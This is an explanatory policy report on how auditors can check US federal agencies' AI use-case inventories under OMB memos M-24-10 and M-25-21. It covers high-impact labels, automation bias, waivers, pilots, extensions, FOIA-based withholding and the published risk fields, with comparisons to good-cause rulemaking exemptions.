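OPM and its critics disagree partly because OPM takes the basis of a decision to be what justifies it, while its critics take it to be what caused it. Suppose two applicants for an interview are equally well qualified and the AI recommends one of them. The official reads both files, finds that the evidence supports the recommendation, and writes a good justification from the record. The official could have justified choosing the other applicant equally well, so the AI determined who got the interview even though the decision has a sound independent basis.

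OPM partly addresses this by requiring that the official "would reach the same result" from the source documents alone. That is the right test, but a reviewer who has already seen the recommendation can't reliably judge whether they would have reached the same result without it. In 2024, OMB called this problem automation bias and defined it as people's tendency to favor automated suggestions too much and to ignore or fail to look for contrary information. In M-24-10, OMB required agencies to train operators to combat it. In M-25-21, OMB kept the training requirement but removed the definition and the reference to automation bias.

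Time pressure makes the problem worse. If the specialist spends ten minutes on each of the 400 applications, the review takes about 67 hours. A tool that highlights evidence might shorten that without replacing the specialist's judgment. But a tool that recommends ten people saves much of its time because the specialist doesn't read the other 390 files closely, and the AI's mistakes would hurt those applicants most. The more time a recommendation tool saves, the less likely the agency is to be meeting OPM's conditions.

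Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that the principal-basis test was "extremely narrow." Friedler said that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her question is easier to answer, but it would also cover a tool that transcribes an interview or puts documents in date order. Commenters on the draft of M-24-10 complained about this kind of breadth in 2023.

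The defenders have the better evidence on how agencies have behaved so far, because agencies kept most of the labels Brookings could trace. The critics are right about the test itself, which depends on something the official may not know and the agency doesn't have to measure.

### How to check a label

An auditor should read each entry's description of the tool's purpose and outputs before considering its label. Any use that fits one of the 15 categories should be labeled high-impact or have a determination that it is not. If it has neither, the agency may have read the presumption literally or overlooked the use. Comparing entries with the 2024 lists also helps find uses, such as audit selection, that no longer have their own category.

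If a use has a determination, the agency should have published a summary and justification. A useful summary explains what the official sees and does, as OPM's model wording requires. If it mentions only that a human makes the final decision, the auditor can ask for the full written determination and the facts behind it, starting with whether the official opens the underlying record in every case or only in those the AI flags. If the tool ranks or triages cases, the agency should also explain what happens to those near the bottom.

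Workload can be a good test of those answers. If an agency says three employees independently reviewed 20,000 cases in a month, each handled more than 300 every working day. Staff working at that pace probably rely heavily on the AI, whatever the written procedure requires.

The agency itself can test reliance more directly by having officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output, then comparing the results with decisions that other officials made with it. If the AI's recommendation regularly changes the outcome, the tool is a principal basis in practice. Counting how often officials overrule the AI is easier, but the result is harder to interpret because a low rate could mean either that the AI is accurate or that nobody is checking it. M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to do either, but including the results would make an impact assessment or a determination much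 more persuasive.

An auditor should save a copy of each inventory an agency posts and compare the labels across versions. The EPA and the Energy Department changed their labels between annual inventories, so the latest version alone would not show that the tools had ever been classed as high-impact. When a label disappears close to a deadline, the auditor can ask how staff use of the tool has changed. If it hasn't, the agency should be able to explain why the original label was wrong.

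## Checking waivers, extensions and pilots

An agency that accepts the high-impact label can still avoid the minimum practices in two ways. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system or certify a use as a pilot. Under the 2024 rules, an agency could also ask OMB for more time.

### How a waiver works

In M-25-21, OMB limits each waiver to a specific AI application or component, so an agency can't use one waiver to cover all its face recognition tools.

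1. Staff assess the risks of the system in the setting where the agency uses it.
2. The chief AI officer consults other relevant officials and makes a written finding that one of two grounds applies. Either following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The chief AI officer can't delegate this decision.
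3. Within 30 days, the chief AI officer reports the waiver's scope, justification and evidence to OMB.
4. The agency publishes a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it.
5. Every year, the chief AI officer certifies that the waiver is still valid. If the system or its setting changes significantly, the officer has to reassess it sooner, and can revoke it at any time.

The first ground covers cases where applying the safeguard would do harm. For example, a veterans' hospital might rely on a model that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis. If the agency discovers that the model has had no independent review, switching it off until it gets one could be more dangerous than leaving it on. The second ground is looser, because OMB doesn't explain what makes an operation critical or an impediment unacceptable.

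OMB's 2024 instructions had the same two grounds in nearly identical words, although Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the second as more permissive than the Biden administration's standard. Langevin is more convincing about the officials who decide on waivers. Some chief AI officers have technical expertise and their own staff, while others hold the post temporarily or alongside unrelated duties. OMB also makes them responsible for promoting AI adoption, so they may want the system to keep running.

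OMB doesn't limit how many practices a chief AI officer can waive for one system, or how many times the officer can renew a waiver.

### How a pilot qualifies

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it meets four conditions. It must be limited in scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify that it can go ahead, and the agency must track the certification centrally. When possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

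The last two conditions depend heavily on their qualifiers. An agency testing the benefit-fraud tool described earlier would not let claimants opt out, because dishonest ones would do so. It could reasonably say that offering a choice wasn't possible and run the pilot anyway, and claimants might never know they were part of it.

OMB doesn't require agencies to publish pilot certifications or report them to OMB, and the inventory has no field for them. OMB's 2025 instructions define a pilot as a use deployed "in a limited test or pilot capacity," so an entry can have that label even if the chief AI officer never approved the pilot. Agencies must apply the minimum practices to a high-impact pilot that isn't certified. But because they can leave the risk fields blank for pilots, the public may not be able to tell a certified pilot from an uncertified one.

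### The 206 extensions under the 2024 rules

M-24-10 gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to put the minimum practices in place. If an agency couldn't do this for a particular use, it had until October 15 to ask OMB for up to one more year. It had to explain why it couldn't comply, how it would limit the risks in the meantime, and how it would put all the practices in place. OMB did not allow renewals.

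Most agencies with high-stakes AI needed the extra time. The CIO Council, a group of federal chief information officers, reported in its summary, *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), that agencies had flagged 227 uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting by December 16, 2024, and that 206 of these (91%) had received extensions. Agencies most often asked for more time to arrange independent evaluations, reduce emerging risks and complete AI impact assessments.

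OMB considered the agencies' reasons for requesting extensions, their plans to limit the risks, and whether refusing would interrupt critical services by forcing the AI offline. The CIO Council doesn't say how many requests OMB refused, so it isn't clear how strict this review was.

The 91% figure comes from an early count. Late submissions raised the number of flagged uses to 351, so the 206 extensions cover about 59% of the final list, or more if some late entries also had extensions. Even at 59%, most of the uses agencies considered risky were not ready after eight months' notice.

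Extensions were easier for outsiders to check than the current exceptions. The 2024 inventory form asked whether the agency had requested an extension for each flagged use, and every extension had an end date. The longest would have ended on December 1, 2025. Before then, OMB moved the deadline for every agency to April 3, 2026, 16 months after the original one. M-25-21 has no provision for extensions.

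### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies in April 2026 what they had done to comply. Most didn't mention waivers in their inventories, and a few listed waivers as an option but hadn't used any.

The Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department reported that its chief AI officer had waived the independent review and told OMB. But it also marked the tool as not high-impact, so the review wasn't required in the first place. Someone may have been unusually careful, or may have chosen the wrong answer on the form. Either way, the entry shows very little about how an agency would justify waiving a safeguard for a tool that affects people's rights.

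Most agencies published their compliance plans in the fall of 2025, but the plans contain little more information. Langevin examined four. The Labor Department and a small agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., expected to have no waivers. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration didn't disclose whether they had any.

Some agencies changed the status of their tools instead. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) moved four high-impact uses from deployed to pre-deployment or retired, which freed them from the minimum practices. The State Department told FedScoop that it hadn't decommissioned any AI, but a high-impact use that had been a pilot earlier in the year was listed as retired in its April inventory. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't meet the standards. Homeland Security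 returned a license plate tool to pilot status.

These changes may mean the rules are working. If VA staff stopped using the four tools, the department did what OMB requires. The pre-deployment label would be wrong only if staff kept using a tool, because OMB reserves that label for AI that an agency is still developing or buying.

### Why agencies rarely choose a waiver

The other ways to avoid the minimum practices involve less work, and most of them also free the agency from more of the practices.

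| Option | Who approves it | What the agency must write | What the public should see | Which practices stop applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The chief AI officer in person | A risk assessment, a written finding, a report to OMB and a yearly certification | A summary with reasons | Only those waived |
| Pilot | The chief AI officer | A certification | The word "pilot" in the inventory | All, except where practicable |
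| Determination that the use isn't high-impact | An appropriate official | Written documentation | A summary with reasons | All |
| Move to pre-deployment or retired | Nobody specified | Nothing specified | A new status in the inventory | All, but staff must stop using the tool |

A waiver also attracts the most unwelcome attention, because the agency has to tell the public that a tool can seriously affect people, that it lacks a safeguard, and that a senior official has accepted this. An agency that writes a determination can instead present the tool as ordinary. OPM's August memo on hiring made determinations even easier.

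The numbers fit this explanation. Agencies reported 110 determinations in their 2025 inventories, while FedScoop's check of 28 agencies found almost no waivers. But many of those determinations may be correct, and a tool that isn't high-impact doesn't need a waiver.

The wording of the practices also reduces the need for waivers. Agencies have to offer appeals, seek feedback and build in fail-safes only where this is appropriate or practicable, so an agency that thinks an appeal process would be inappropriate doesn't need a waiver to go without one. Testing, the impact assessment and operator training have no such qualifiers, so agencies are most likely to need waivers for these practices. The Los Alamos waiver was for the independent review, which is part of the impact assessment.

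FedScoop checked for waivers soon after April 3, 2026, when agencies first needed them under M-25-21. Nobody appears to have published a later government-wide count, so the 2026 inventories will be a better test of how often agencies use waivers. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach.

### Do few waivers mean good compliance?

It is also possible that agencies don't need waivers because they follow the practices. The VA is the best evidence, since it completed every risk field for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and changed the status of only four others. Agencies also had plenty of time, because the 2024 memo had already required similar practices. The new rules are also easier to meet. Independent evaluation was one of the hardest practices for agencies in 2024, when the chief AI officer, an oversight board or a similar office had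 to do it. Now anyone at the agency who had no part in developing the system can do it.

But some agencies had neither a waiver nor full compliance. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements when FedScoop checked. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about an appeal process. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in development and the independent review as unfinished. If that use was already in operation, NASA should have had a waiver or stopped using it.

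Brookings' finding that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some risk information is weaker evidence than it looks, because it almost certainly predates the VA's update. The 90 uses that the VA completed are at least a fifth of all high-impact uses, so the current figure must be lower. Still, good compliance explains the lack of waivers at the VA much better than it does elsewhere.

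An outsider therefore learns little from the number of waivers alone, because an agency that follows every practice and one that ignores them all would both report none.

### The good cause exception

Federal agencies have been excusing themselves from notice and comment, another public safeguard, for much longer than they have been waiving AI requirements. Before an agency issues a binding regulation, it normally has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets an agency skip these steps when it finds "good cause" to believe they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." As with an AI waiver, the agency makes the decision itself and has to give its reasons.

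GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) measured how often agencies skipped the proposal stage, using a sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010. Agencies skipped it for about 35% of major rules (mostly those with economic effects of at least $100 million a year) and 44% of nonmajor ones. They cited good cause for 77% of the major rules issued this way and 61% of the nonmajor ones, which works out to about 27% of all rules in each group.

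GAO did not judge whether the agencies' claims of good cause were justified, so the 27% doesn't measure abuse. Some of these rules only corrected technical errors or copied requirements Congress had already written, so comments would have changed nothing. The study gives better evidence about what agencies did afterwards. GAO looked more closely at 123 major rules issued without a proposal. Agencies invited comments on 77 of them after publication, but never responded or issued a follow-up rule for 26 of those. One of the 26, which defined pre-existing conditions under the Affordable Care Act, drew 4,627 comments. When agencies did respond, they often improved their rules.

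GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found a similar pattern in major "interim final" rules, which take effect at once and invite comments later. Between January 2013 and January 2025, agencies issued 116 of these without a proposal, citing good cause for 82 (71%), and never issued a final rule for 64 of the 116. Many were pandemic measures, including 30 for a temporary loan program, so some may have had little left to finalize. But an interim rule resembles an AI pilot in that the agency acts first and promises to check later, and these figures show how often that later step can be skipped.

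Courts read the good cause exception narrowly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), an agency that claims an emergency needs specific evidence of harm in its records. The Federal Aviation Administration won a case over helicopter safety rules in Hawaii because there had been seven fatal accidents in the previous nine months. The federal energy regulator lost when it claimed, without evidence, that developers would rush to build harmful projects if it announced stricter permit rules in advance.

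An agency also can't rely on an emergency caused by its own delay. In another case, a court rejected emergency aviation rules that the agency had taken two years to issue. Ordinary business costs usually don't give an agency good cause either. In 2012 an appeals court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had skipped public comment to relieve a manufacturer of a compliance burden sooner. The court reasoned that otherwise almost any new regulation would give an agency good cause.

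Courts can strike down a rule if the agency lacked good cause to skip public comment, but they are often too slow. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026), a Harvard Law School paper, describes a July 2025 rule in which the EPA delayed emissions deadlines for steel plants. Environmental groups sued that month. The EPA then took comments and issued a final version in December. In July 2026, after the plants had already benefited from the delay, the court dismissed the challenge to the first rule as moot because it could offer "no meaningful relief" even if the EPA had lacked good cause.

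Agencies often claim good cause even though courts read it narrowly, probably because adding a brief statement to a rule they are already publishing saves them months of work. An AI waiver takes more paperwork and may excuse the agency from only one required practice, so agencies have much less reason to use it.

Since the public probably can't enforce M-25-21 in court, OMB and readers of the published summary are the main outside check on a waiver. They can ask the questions that judges ask about good cause.

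### Signs of misuse

The length of a pilot is the easiest thing to check. Agencies have to report each pilot's start date, so an auditor can sort the pilots by age. OMB sets no maximum length, but in 2024 it gave agencies at most one extra year to meet the minimum practices, so a year is a sensible benchmark. If a high-impact pilot has run longer than that, the auditor should ask when it will end and what the agency still needs to learn. Even a three-month pilot is too large if it covers every applicant in several states, because it isn't limited in scale.

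Dates can also contradict a label. The 2025 form has a single field for the date a use became operational or a pilot began, so the date alone doesn't show which happened. The 2024 form had a separate field for the implementation date. If an agency filled in that field in 2024 and now calls the same use a pilot, it should be able to explain what it scaled back. A use marked as pre-deployment shouldn't have an operational date unless the agency has withdrawn it from service.

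The VA's four uses will need to be checked again in the 2026 inventory. Any that the VA has retired should still be listed as retired, and any that it has put back into service should have complete risk fields. If a tool went back into service soon after the deadline with blank fields, the VA may have changed its status only to avoid the practices. An auditor can also look for training sessions, contract renewals or press releases that show staff using a tool while it was officially in development.

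A waiver summary should name the practice being waived, the ground for waiving it and the facts behind the decision. If it only repeats OMB's wording about an unacceptable impediment, the auditor can ask for the risk assessment, which has to be specific to that system. Lack of time is a weak reason, because agencies had a year's notice of the deadline. Cost alone is also weak, unless the agency can show which critical operation would suffer. Identical reasons for different systems suggest that nobody assessed them separately.

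Renewals should be checked just as carefully. Most of the first yearly certifications under M-25-21 will be due in 2027. A waiver that an agency renews with the same explanation may have become permanent. The agency should be able to say what it has done to make the waiver unnecessary since first granting it. For the hospital's sepsis model, the agency would need to explain why nobody had managed to review it in a year.

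## Checking what is withheld from the public, with the record of FOIA exemptions

An auditor can question a system's label, waiver or pilot status only if the agency has published an entry for it. OMB lets agencies withhold some entries, largely on grounds taken from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the 1966 law that lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Agencies, requesters and judges have argued over those grounds for six decades, and the government counts how often agencies use each one.

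### What agencies may withhold

OMB's 2025 instructions let an agency remove a use from its public inventory if sharing it would be inconsistent with law or government-wide policy, and they give the FOIA exemptions as an example. If the law protects only some details, the rest of the entry stays public. The reasons OMB rejects for withholding include embarrassment, inefficiency, hiding violations of law, and the fact that the public never deals with the system.

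Each agency applies these rules to itself. For each use, an official answers a multiple-choice question on the form about whether to withhold it, and the public doesn't see the answer if the agency removes the whole entry. The words "such as" also allow reasons outside FOIA, including government-wide rules on handling sensitive but unclassified information.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) treats waivers and determinations differently when the AI use itself is withheld from the public. M-25-21 calls for public summaries of both and promises detailed instructions. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) covered determinations, extensions and waivers, but the 2025 instructions explain only waivers, including the count of those for withheld uses. Agencies must still publish determinations, which M-25-21 gave them 365 days to do, but no rule requires them to count determinations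 about withheld uses.

Suppose a law enforcement agency withholds a tool that ranks suspects. If its chief AI officer waives testing for the tool, the agency has to publish a number on its website. If another official decides that the tool isn't high-impact, all seven minimum practices stop applying and the agency doesn't have to publish anything. The 110 determinations in the 2025 inventories therefore cover only uses that agencies chose to publish.

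### How much agencies withhold

Nobody outside government knows how many AI uses agencies have withheld. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register built from OMB's 2025 file, counts 24 entries marked as withheld, including 15 at NASA and three at the Environmental Protection Agency. It shows none at the Justice Department, which has acknowledged withholding some information. The count covers only entries that agencies posted without full details, so it doesn't include any that an agency removed.

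In a note to its 2024 *AI Inventory*, the Justice Department said it withheld some sensitive law enforcement information, applied the FOIA standard and "erred toward partial release rather than full withholding." OMB asks for this approach, but the note doesn't give the number of entries affected.

An agency can also publish an entry that reveals almost nothing, and it doesn't need to claim an exemption to do so. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found many vague descriptions in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory, including one that described an FBI tool's output only as "text." An auditor can't tell from that entry whether the FBI was protecting an investigative method or someone filled in the form carelessly.

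Officials sometimes mention an agency's total number of AI uses in public. In August 2026, the FBI's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, told a conference that the bureau had 139 approved AI uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The inventory posted in January listed 50. Growth may explain much of the gap, since the bureau's listed uses more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and the FBI told FedScoop that new approvals would appear in the next annual inventory.

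The 2026 inventory will test that explanation. If it lists far fewer than 139 FBI uses, the auditor can ask the FBI how many of the unlisted uses are research, part of a national security system, reported as common uses, or withheld. The FBI can answer with a count for each category, without revealing anything about individual tools.

### The nine FOIA exemptions

FOIA requires an agency to release a record unless one of nine exemptions applies. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) shows how often agencies cited each in the fiscal year ending September 2025.

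| Exemption | What it protects | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified national security information | 0.21% |
| 2 | Internal personnel rules | 0.11% |
| 3 | Information that another statute keeps secret | 7.11% |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | 0.68% |
| 5 | Internal deliberation and privileged advice | 6.03% |
| 6 | Personal privacy | 36.02% |
| 7 | Law enforcement records, on six grounds | 49.82%, including 25.07% for privacy and 23.45% for techniques |
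| 8 | Reports on the supervision of banks | 0.02% |
| 9 | Geological data about wells | 0.01% |

Agencies decided what to release for 824,767 requests that year, releasing everything in 18.9%, part in 74.8% and nothing in 6.3%. The Department of Homeland Security received 60% of all requests, and many of its requesters want immigration files, which contain a lot of personal information. That helps explain why the two privacy grounds make up 61% of citations.

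An inventory entry contains very little personal information, so the two privacy exemptions should rarely apply to one. Of the remaining citations, about 60% are for law enforcement techniques, 18% for information protected by other statutes, and 15% for internal deliberation. Business secrets make up less than 2%, but they may matter more for AI because agencies buy so much of it from vendors.

### Four exemptions that matter for AI

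Exemption 3 covers information that other laws protect from disclosure. The tax code, for example, lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) withhold its standards for selecting returns for audit if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. That would justify withholding the details that raise a taxpayer's score, but it would be a poor reason to hide the agency's use of AI to choose returns, which it has already disclosed.

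Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information "obtained from a person and privileged or ..." as FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* quotes the statute. A "person" can be a company but not the agency itself. A vendor's description of its model can therefore qualify. The agency's own test results are harder to withhold under the exemption, unless they would reveal something the vendor supplied in confidence.

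**Exemption 5** protects advice and drafts that come before a decision, so that officials can argue frankly, but it generally doesn't protect the decision itself or the reasons officials adopted for it. An agency would therefore struggle to withhold a signed determination on this ground. The independent reviewer's comments on an impact assessment, which may be the most revealing part of the file, are easier to withhold because the reviewer writes them before an official accepts the risk.

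Exemption 7(E) protects techniques and procedures for investigations and prosecutions, along with guidelines whose release could help people evade the law. Courts have generally refused to apply it to techniques the public already knows about. An agency could use it to withhold the match score at which its face recognition software reports a hit, but would find it harder to withhold the fact that it uses face recognition.

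### What happened when the law changed

Exemption 2 once covered much more than personnel rules. In *Crooker v. ATF* (1981), an appeals court let agencies use it to withhold any predominantly internal record whose release would significantly risk helping people get around the law. Lawyers called this reading "High 2." Glen Milner, an activist in the Puget Sound area of Washington State, asked the Navy for maps showing how far an explosion at a local ammunition depot might reach. The Navy refused under High 2, arguing that the maps would show an attacker the best targets.

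In March 2011, the Supreme Court ruled in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* that FOIA's Exemption 2 covers only employee relations and human resources. Agencies cited the exemption 79,544 times in 2009 and 24,440 times in 2011, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Government adapts to loss of "High 2" exemption*. The ruling doesn't account for the whole drop. The Department of Justice put the decline in 2011 alone at 62%, which implies about 64,000 citations in 2010, already about a fifth fewer than in 2009. Attorney General Eric Holder was urging agencies at the time to release records even where an exemption applied.

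Milner never received the maps he had requested. The Department of Justice's guidance to agencies, *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner*, suggested other exemptions for the same material. It also advised agencies to read "law enforcement" broadly enough to include preventing future crimes, which opened Exemption 7 to many security records. In December 2011, Congress passed a law that let the Defense Department withhold "critical infrastructure security information," and the Defense Department used it to keep the maps secret.

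The ruling still did some good. The new law requires the department to weigh the public interest, put its decision in writing and publish it, none of which High 2 had required. Milner received about 20 more pages, including the Navy's plan for handling a burning ammunition ship, and thought the new statute was "a little more liberal." But agencies didn't become more open overall. *The Freedom of Information Act* (Center for Effective Government, 2013) found that in 2012 they were using exemptions more often to redact the records they released.

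If OMB narrowed one ground for withholding AI uses, agencies might similarly switch to another. When agencies stop citing a reason for withholding, an auditor should check whether the entries withheld for that reason have appeared in the inventory.

The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. The agency must also consider releasing part of the record. The act also ended protection for deliberations once they are 25 years old.

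Agencies fully granted just under 41% of processed requests in 2012 and 18.9% in 2025, which makes it hard to argue that the 2016 rule led to much more disclosure in full. The comparison doesn't show that the rule failed, though, because the two figures may not use the same base and the mix of requests has changed.

In 2021 an appeals court ruled largely against the FBI for withholding internal documents about agents who posed as journalists. The bureau had argued in general terms that release would discourage frank discussion, but the court wanted a specific explanation of the foreseeable harm. OMB's inventory instructions don't mention foreseeable harm, although an agency that follows the FOIA standard, as the Justice Department says it does, should apply that test to each field it leaves blank.

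### Vendors' secrets

The third change made it easier to withhold business information. For decades, when a company had to give the government information, courts generally treated it as confidential only if releasing it would make such information harder to obtain in future or cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper requested the amount each store received in food stamp payments. Information now qualifies as confidential if its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private, as quoted in the Cause of Action Institute's *Recent FOIA Exemption 4 decision highlights problems with SCOTUS's holding* (2019).

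*Business Secrecy Expansion and FOIA* (Varadarajan, 2021) gives voting machine software and contractors' prices as examples of secrecy claims that can weaken public accountability. Almost any AI company could meet the new test for its training data, internal test results and instructions to its models, because few companies publish them. The annual figures don't show how much difference the test has made. Agencies still rarely cite Exemption 4, and no one counts the journalists who decide that a request isn't worth filing.

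Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, argues that the ruling has made it easier for firms to hide damaging information, but that two later appeals court decisions could limit the effect. Courts have narrowed the exemption in at least two ways. One came in 2022, when the federal appeals court in New York held that, under the 2016 rule, release must threaten the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. The decision restored part of the old test, although the company won the case.

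In 2023 the appeals court in Washington rejected the government's argument for withholding the names of companies that supplied an execution drug. The companies feared the publicity, but the court held that information isn't commercial merely because releasing it would have commercial consequences. An agency that wants to omit an AI vendor's name from its inventory because the contract is controversial would face the same difficulty.

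The Justice Department has named a vendor even for a sensitive tool. FedScoop reported that the department's office for federal prosecutors listed one use in 2025, a high-impact system for analyzing case information, and named Palantir as the supplier.

Vendors have a fair claim to some secrecy. A company that expects the government to publish its methods may charge more or refuse to sell, and a smaller firm may have little else to protect. But the inventory covers what the tool is for, what it produces and whether the agency has tested it, and an agency can usually report those things without revealing how the model works.

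### AI use that leaves no record

FOIA covers only records that an agency has created or obtained and still controls when the request arrives. A separate law, the Federal Records Act, determines which records an agency must keep. On August 21, 2026, the National Archives, which oversees federal recordkeeping, explained how that law applies to AI in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*.

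Using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record, according to the National Archives. To decide whether material is a record, an agency should consider whether officials used it in official business, relied on it in a decision, shared it with others or put it into an agency system. Records would probably include a meeting summary that staff circulate, documents about buying an AI platform, and code or models developed by or for the agency. Notes that an employee keeps only for convenience are not records, and neither is commercial software that the agency hasn't significantly modified.

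If an official asks a chatbot to summarize a benefit claim and relies on the summary to deny it, that reliance suggests the summary is a record. But the guidance lists AI outputs as likely records if the agency has captured and saved them, and the agency doesn't necessarily possess material that exists only on a company's platform. Even a saved summary might count as an "intermediary" record, which the agency may destroy once it has produced the next document. If the claimant later asks for the summary, the agency may truthfully reply that it has none.

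The National Archives has good reason not to require agencies to keep everything. Agencies have never kept every rough note. The government's bulk AI deals had more than 3.4 million users in May (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*), and most of their prompts would be useless to anyone else.

The gap matters for consequential decisions, because an auditor needs the AI's output and the official's reasons to judge whether the output was a principal basis for the decision. In M-25-21, OMB requires agencies to properly document high-impact systems and, where possible, to have a way to trace their use. An agency that has classed a tool as ordinary has no such duty, so the classification affects what evidence will exist if someone later challenges it.

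A requester has a better chance with documents that the agency has to create. These include contracts, impact assessments, waivers and written determinations.

### The case for secrecy in policing and security

The Supreme Court ruled for Milner but acknowledged that the Navy had a strong interest in protecting its maps. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in *Milner*, thought the old reading of the exemption had worked well for 30 years and produced common-sense results. In 2012, the Defense Department official who reviewed the matter accepted that neighbors had a legitimate interest in knowing what an explosion could do, but concluded that the harm from showing an adversary the depot's weak points was much more serious.

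Secrecy may matter even more for AI. A criminal who learns how a police manual describes a search still has to avoid the search, but one who learns which commercial product an agency uses may be able to buy it and test disguises or transactions until one gets through. A complete inventory also shows which tools an agency lacks. If it lists tools for tracing payments through several cryptocurrencies but not through another, criminals know which one to use. IRS investigators worried about this kind of leak when they left tools off their list.

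NAIAC, the advisory committee that wanted police agencies to list their face recognition tools, found it hard to imagine a police tool whose existence had to be secret, though it did not make that claim about national security agencies. Its view is convincing for face recognition and license plate readers, which the public already knows about, but less so for a new capability that criminals don't suspect, or for a small unit whose few tools would reveal its targets.

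Agencies can protect those cases by withholding the whole entry. The argument for secrecy doesn't extend to the number of entries withheld, because a criminal gains almost nothing from learning whether the Justice Department withheld 12 uses or 40.

### The checks on a FOIA refusal

Someone whose FOIA request is refused can challenge the agency in several ways, almost none of which are available when an entry is missing from an inventory.

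| Check | FOIA request | Entry removed from an inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency tells the requester that it is withholding something | None, except a count of withheld uses with waivers |
| Reason | The agency names the exemption | None |
| Appeal | A review within the agency, with an ombudsman available to help | None |
| Itemized list | The agency usually has to justify each item in a lawsuit | None |
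| Judge | The court decides afresh and the agency has to prove its case | None |
| Statistics | Yearly figures for every exemption | None |

The Office of Government Information Services' *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes how the ombudsman answered more than 6,000 requests for help that fiscal year.

Agencies publicly report how often they use FOIA exclusions, which let them respond to requests for three narrow categories of law enforcement and national security records as if those records were not subject to the law. Melanie Pustay, who then headed the Justice Department's FOIA policy office, told senators that this reporting began in March 2012. In 2025, four agencies used exclusions 75 times. The government could likewise publish the number of AI uses it withholds.

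As for a judge, OMB writes in a footnote to M-25-21 that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public."

FOIA's own checks are slow. Milner spent more than eight years on his request. In fiscal 2025, requests rose by 14% while the staff handling them fell by 14%, and the backlog of appeals more than doubled to 11,652. Agencies received about one appeal for every 21 requests they refused in whole or in part, so most requesters do not appeal a refusal.

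An auditor can still apply these checks to an inventory by filing a FOIA request for the full list the agency sent to OMB, including the column that marks uses for withholding. The agency has to name an exemption for what it deletes and release whatever it can reasonably separate. If it blacks out whole rows, the auditor can count them. The agency might refuse to confirm that a particular tool exists, but it can't easily deny having a list that OMB required it to submit.

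The request should also ask for every determination and waiver, and for a separate count of withheld uses. If the agency refuses, the auditor can look for the tool in privacy assessments, contracts and court filings, because an agency has a weak case for withholding what it has already published.

Members of Congress can take a shorter route through GAO, which has reviewed the inventories that 11 agencies submitted to OMB. GAO could compare those inventories with the public versions and report how many entries each agency removed, without naming the entries.

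## Reading the risk reports, with a worked audit of Homeland Security

When an agency accepts the high-impact label for a system and puts it into full operation, the system's inventory entry must answer nine questions about safeguards. Agencies can keep their impact assessments private, so these answers are often the only public evidence that the safeguards exist.

### What the nine fields ask

Seven of the fields are multiple-choice questions on whether the agency has tested the system, completed an AI impact assessment, had someone independent review the use, and set up monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe and an appeal process. In another field, an official ticks the steps the agency has taken to consult users and the public. The agency answers in its own words only in the field on the system's potential impacts and how the agency identified them.

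OMB doesn't ask for error rates or test results. Its form has fields for links to the privacy impact assessment and open-source code, but not to the AI impact assessment. A "yes" therefore shows only that an official chose it, and an auditor can often learn more from the other answers.

When an agency answers "in progress" for a system that staff already use, it is admitting that they use it without that safeguard. M-25-21 allowed this until April 3, 2026, but OMB now requires the agency to stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer has waived the practice or certified a pilot. For pre-deployment testing, the answer made little sense even before that deadline, because the testing should have been finished before the tool was deployed.

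An agency may be right to answer "Not applicable" for appeals or fail-safes, because OMB requires appeals only when appropriate and fail-safes only where practicable. AI Analytics, which rebuilt OMB's government-wide file as a public register, counts 34 high-impact uses with this answer for appeals, 10 for fail-safes and none for the other safeguards. Agencies seem to have used it only for safeguards that the memo makes conditional, but the auditor should still ask for the reason. The answer "Appeal Precluded by Law" is easier to check, because the agency should be able to name the law.

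A blank field is the hardest to interpret. The auditor should first check the system's stage of development, because agencies can leave the fields blank for pilots and for systems they are still building. If the field is blank for a high-impact system in full operation, the agency has broken the reporting rule, though it may have done the work it failed to report.

### What agencies had filled in by April 2026

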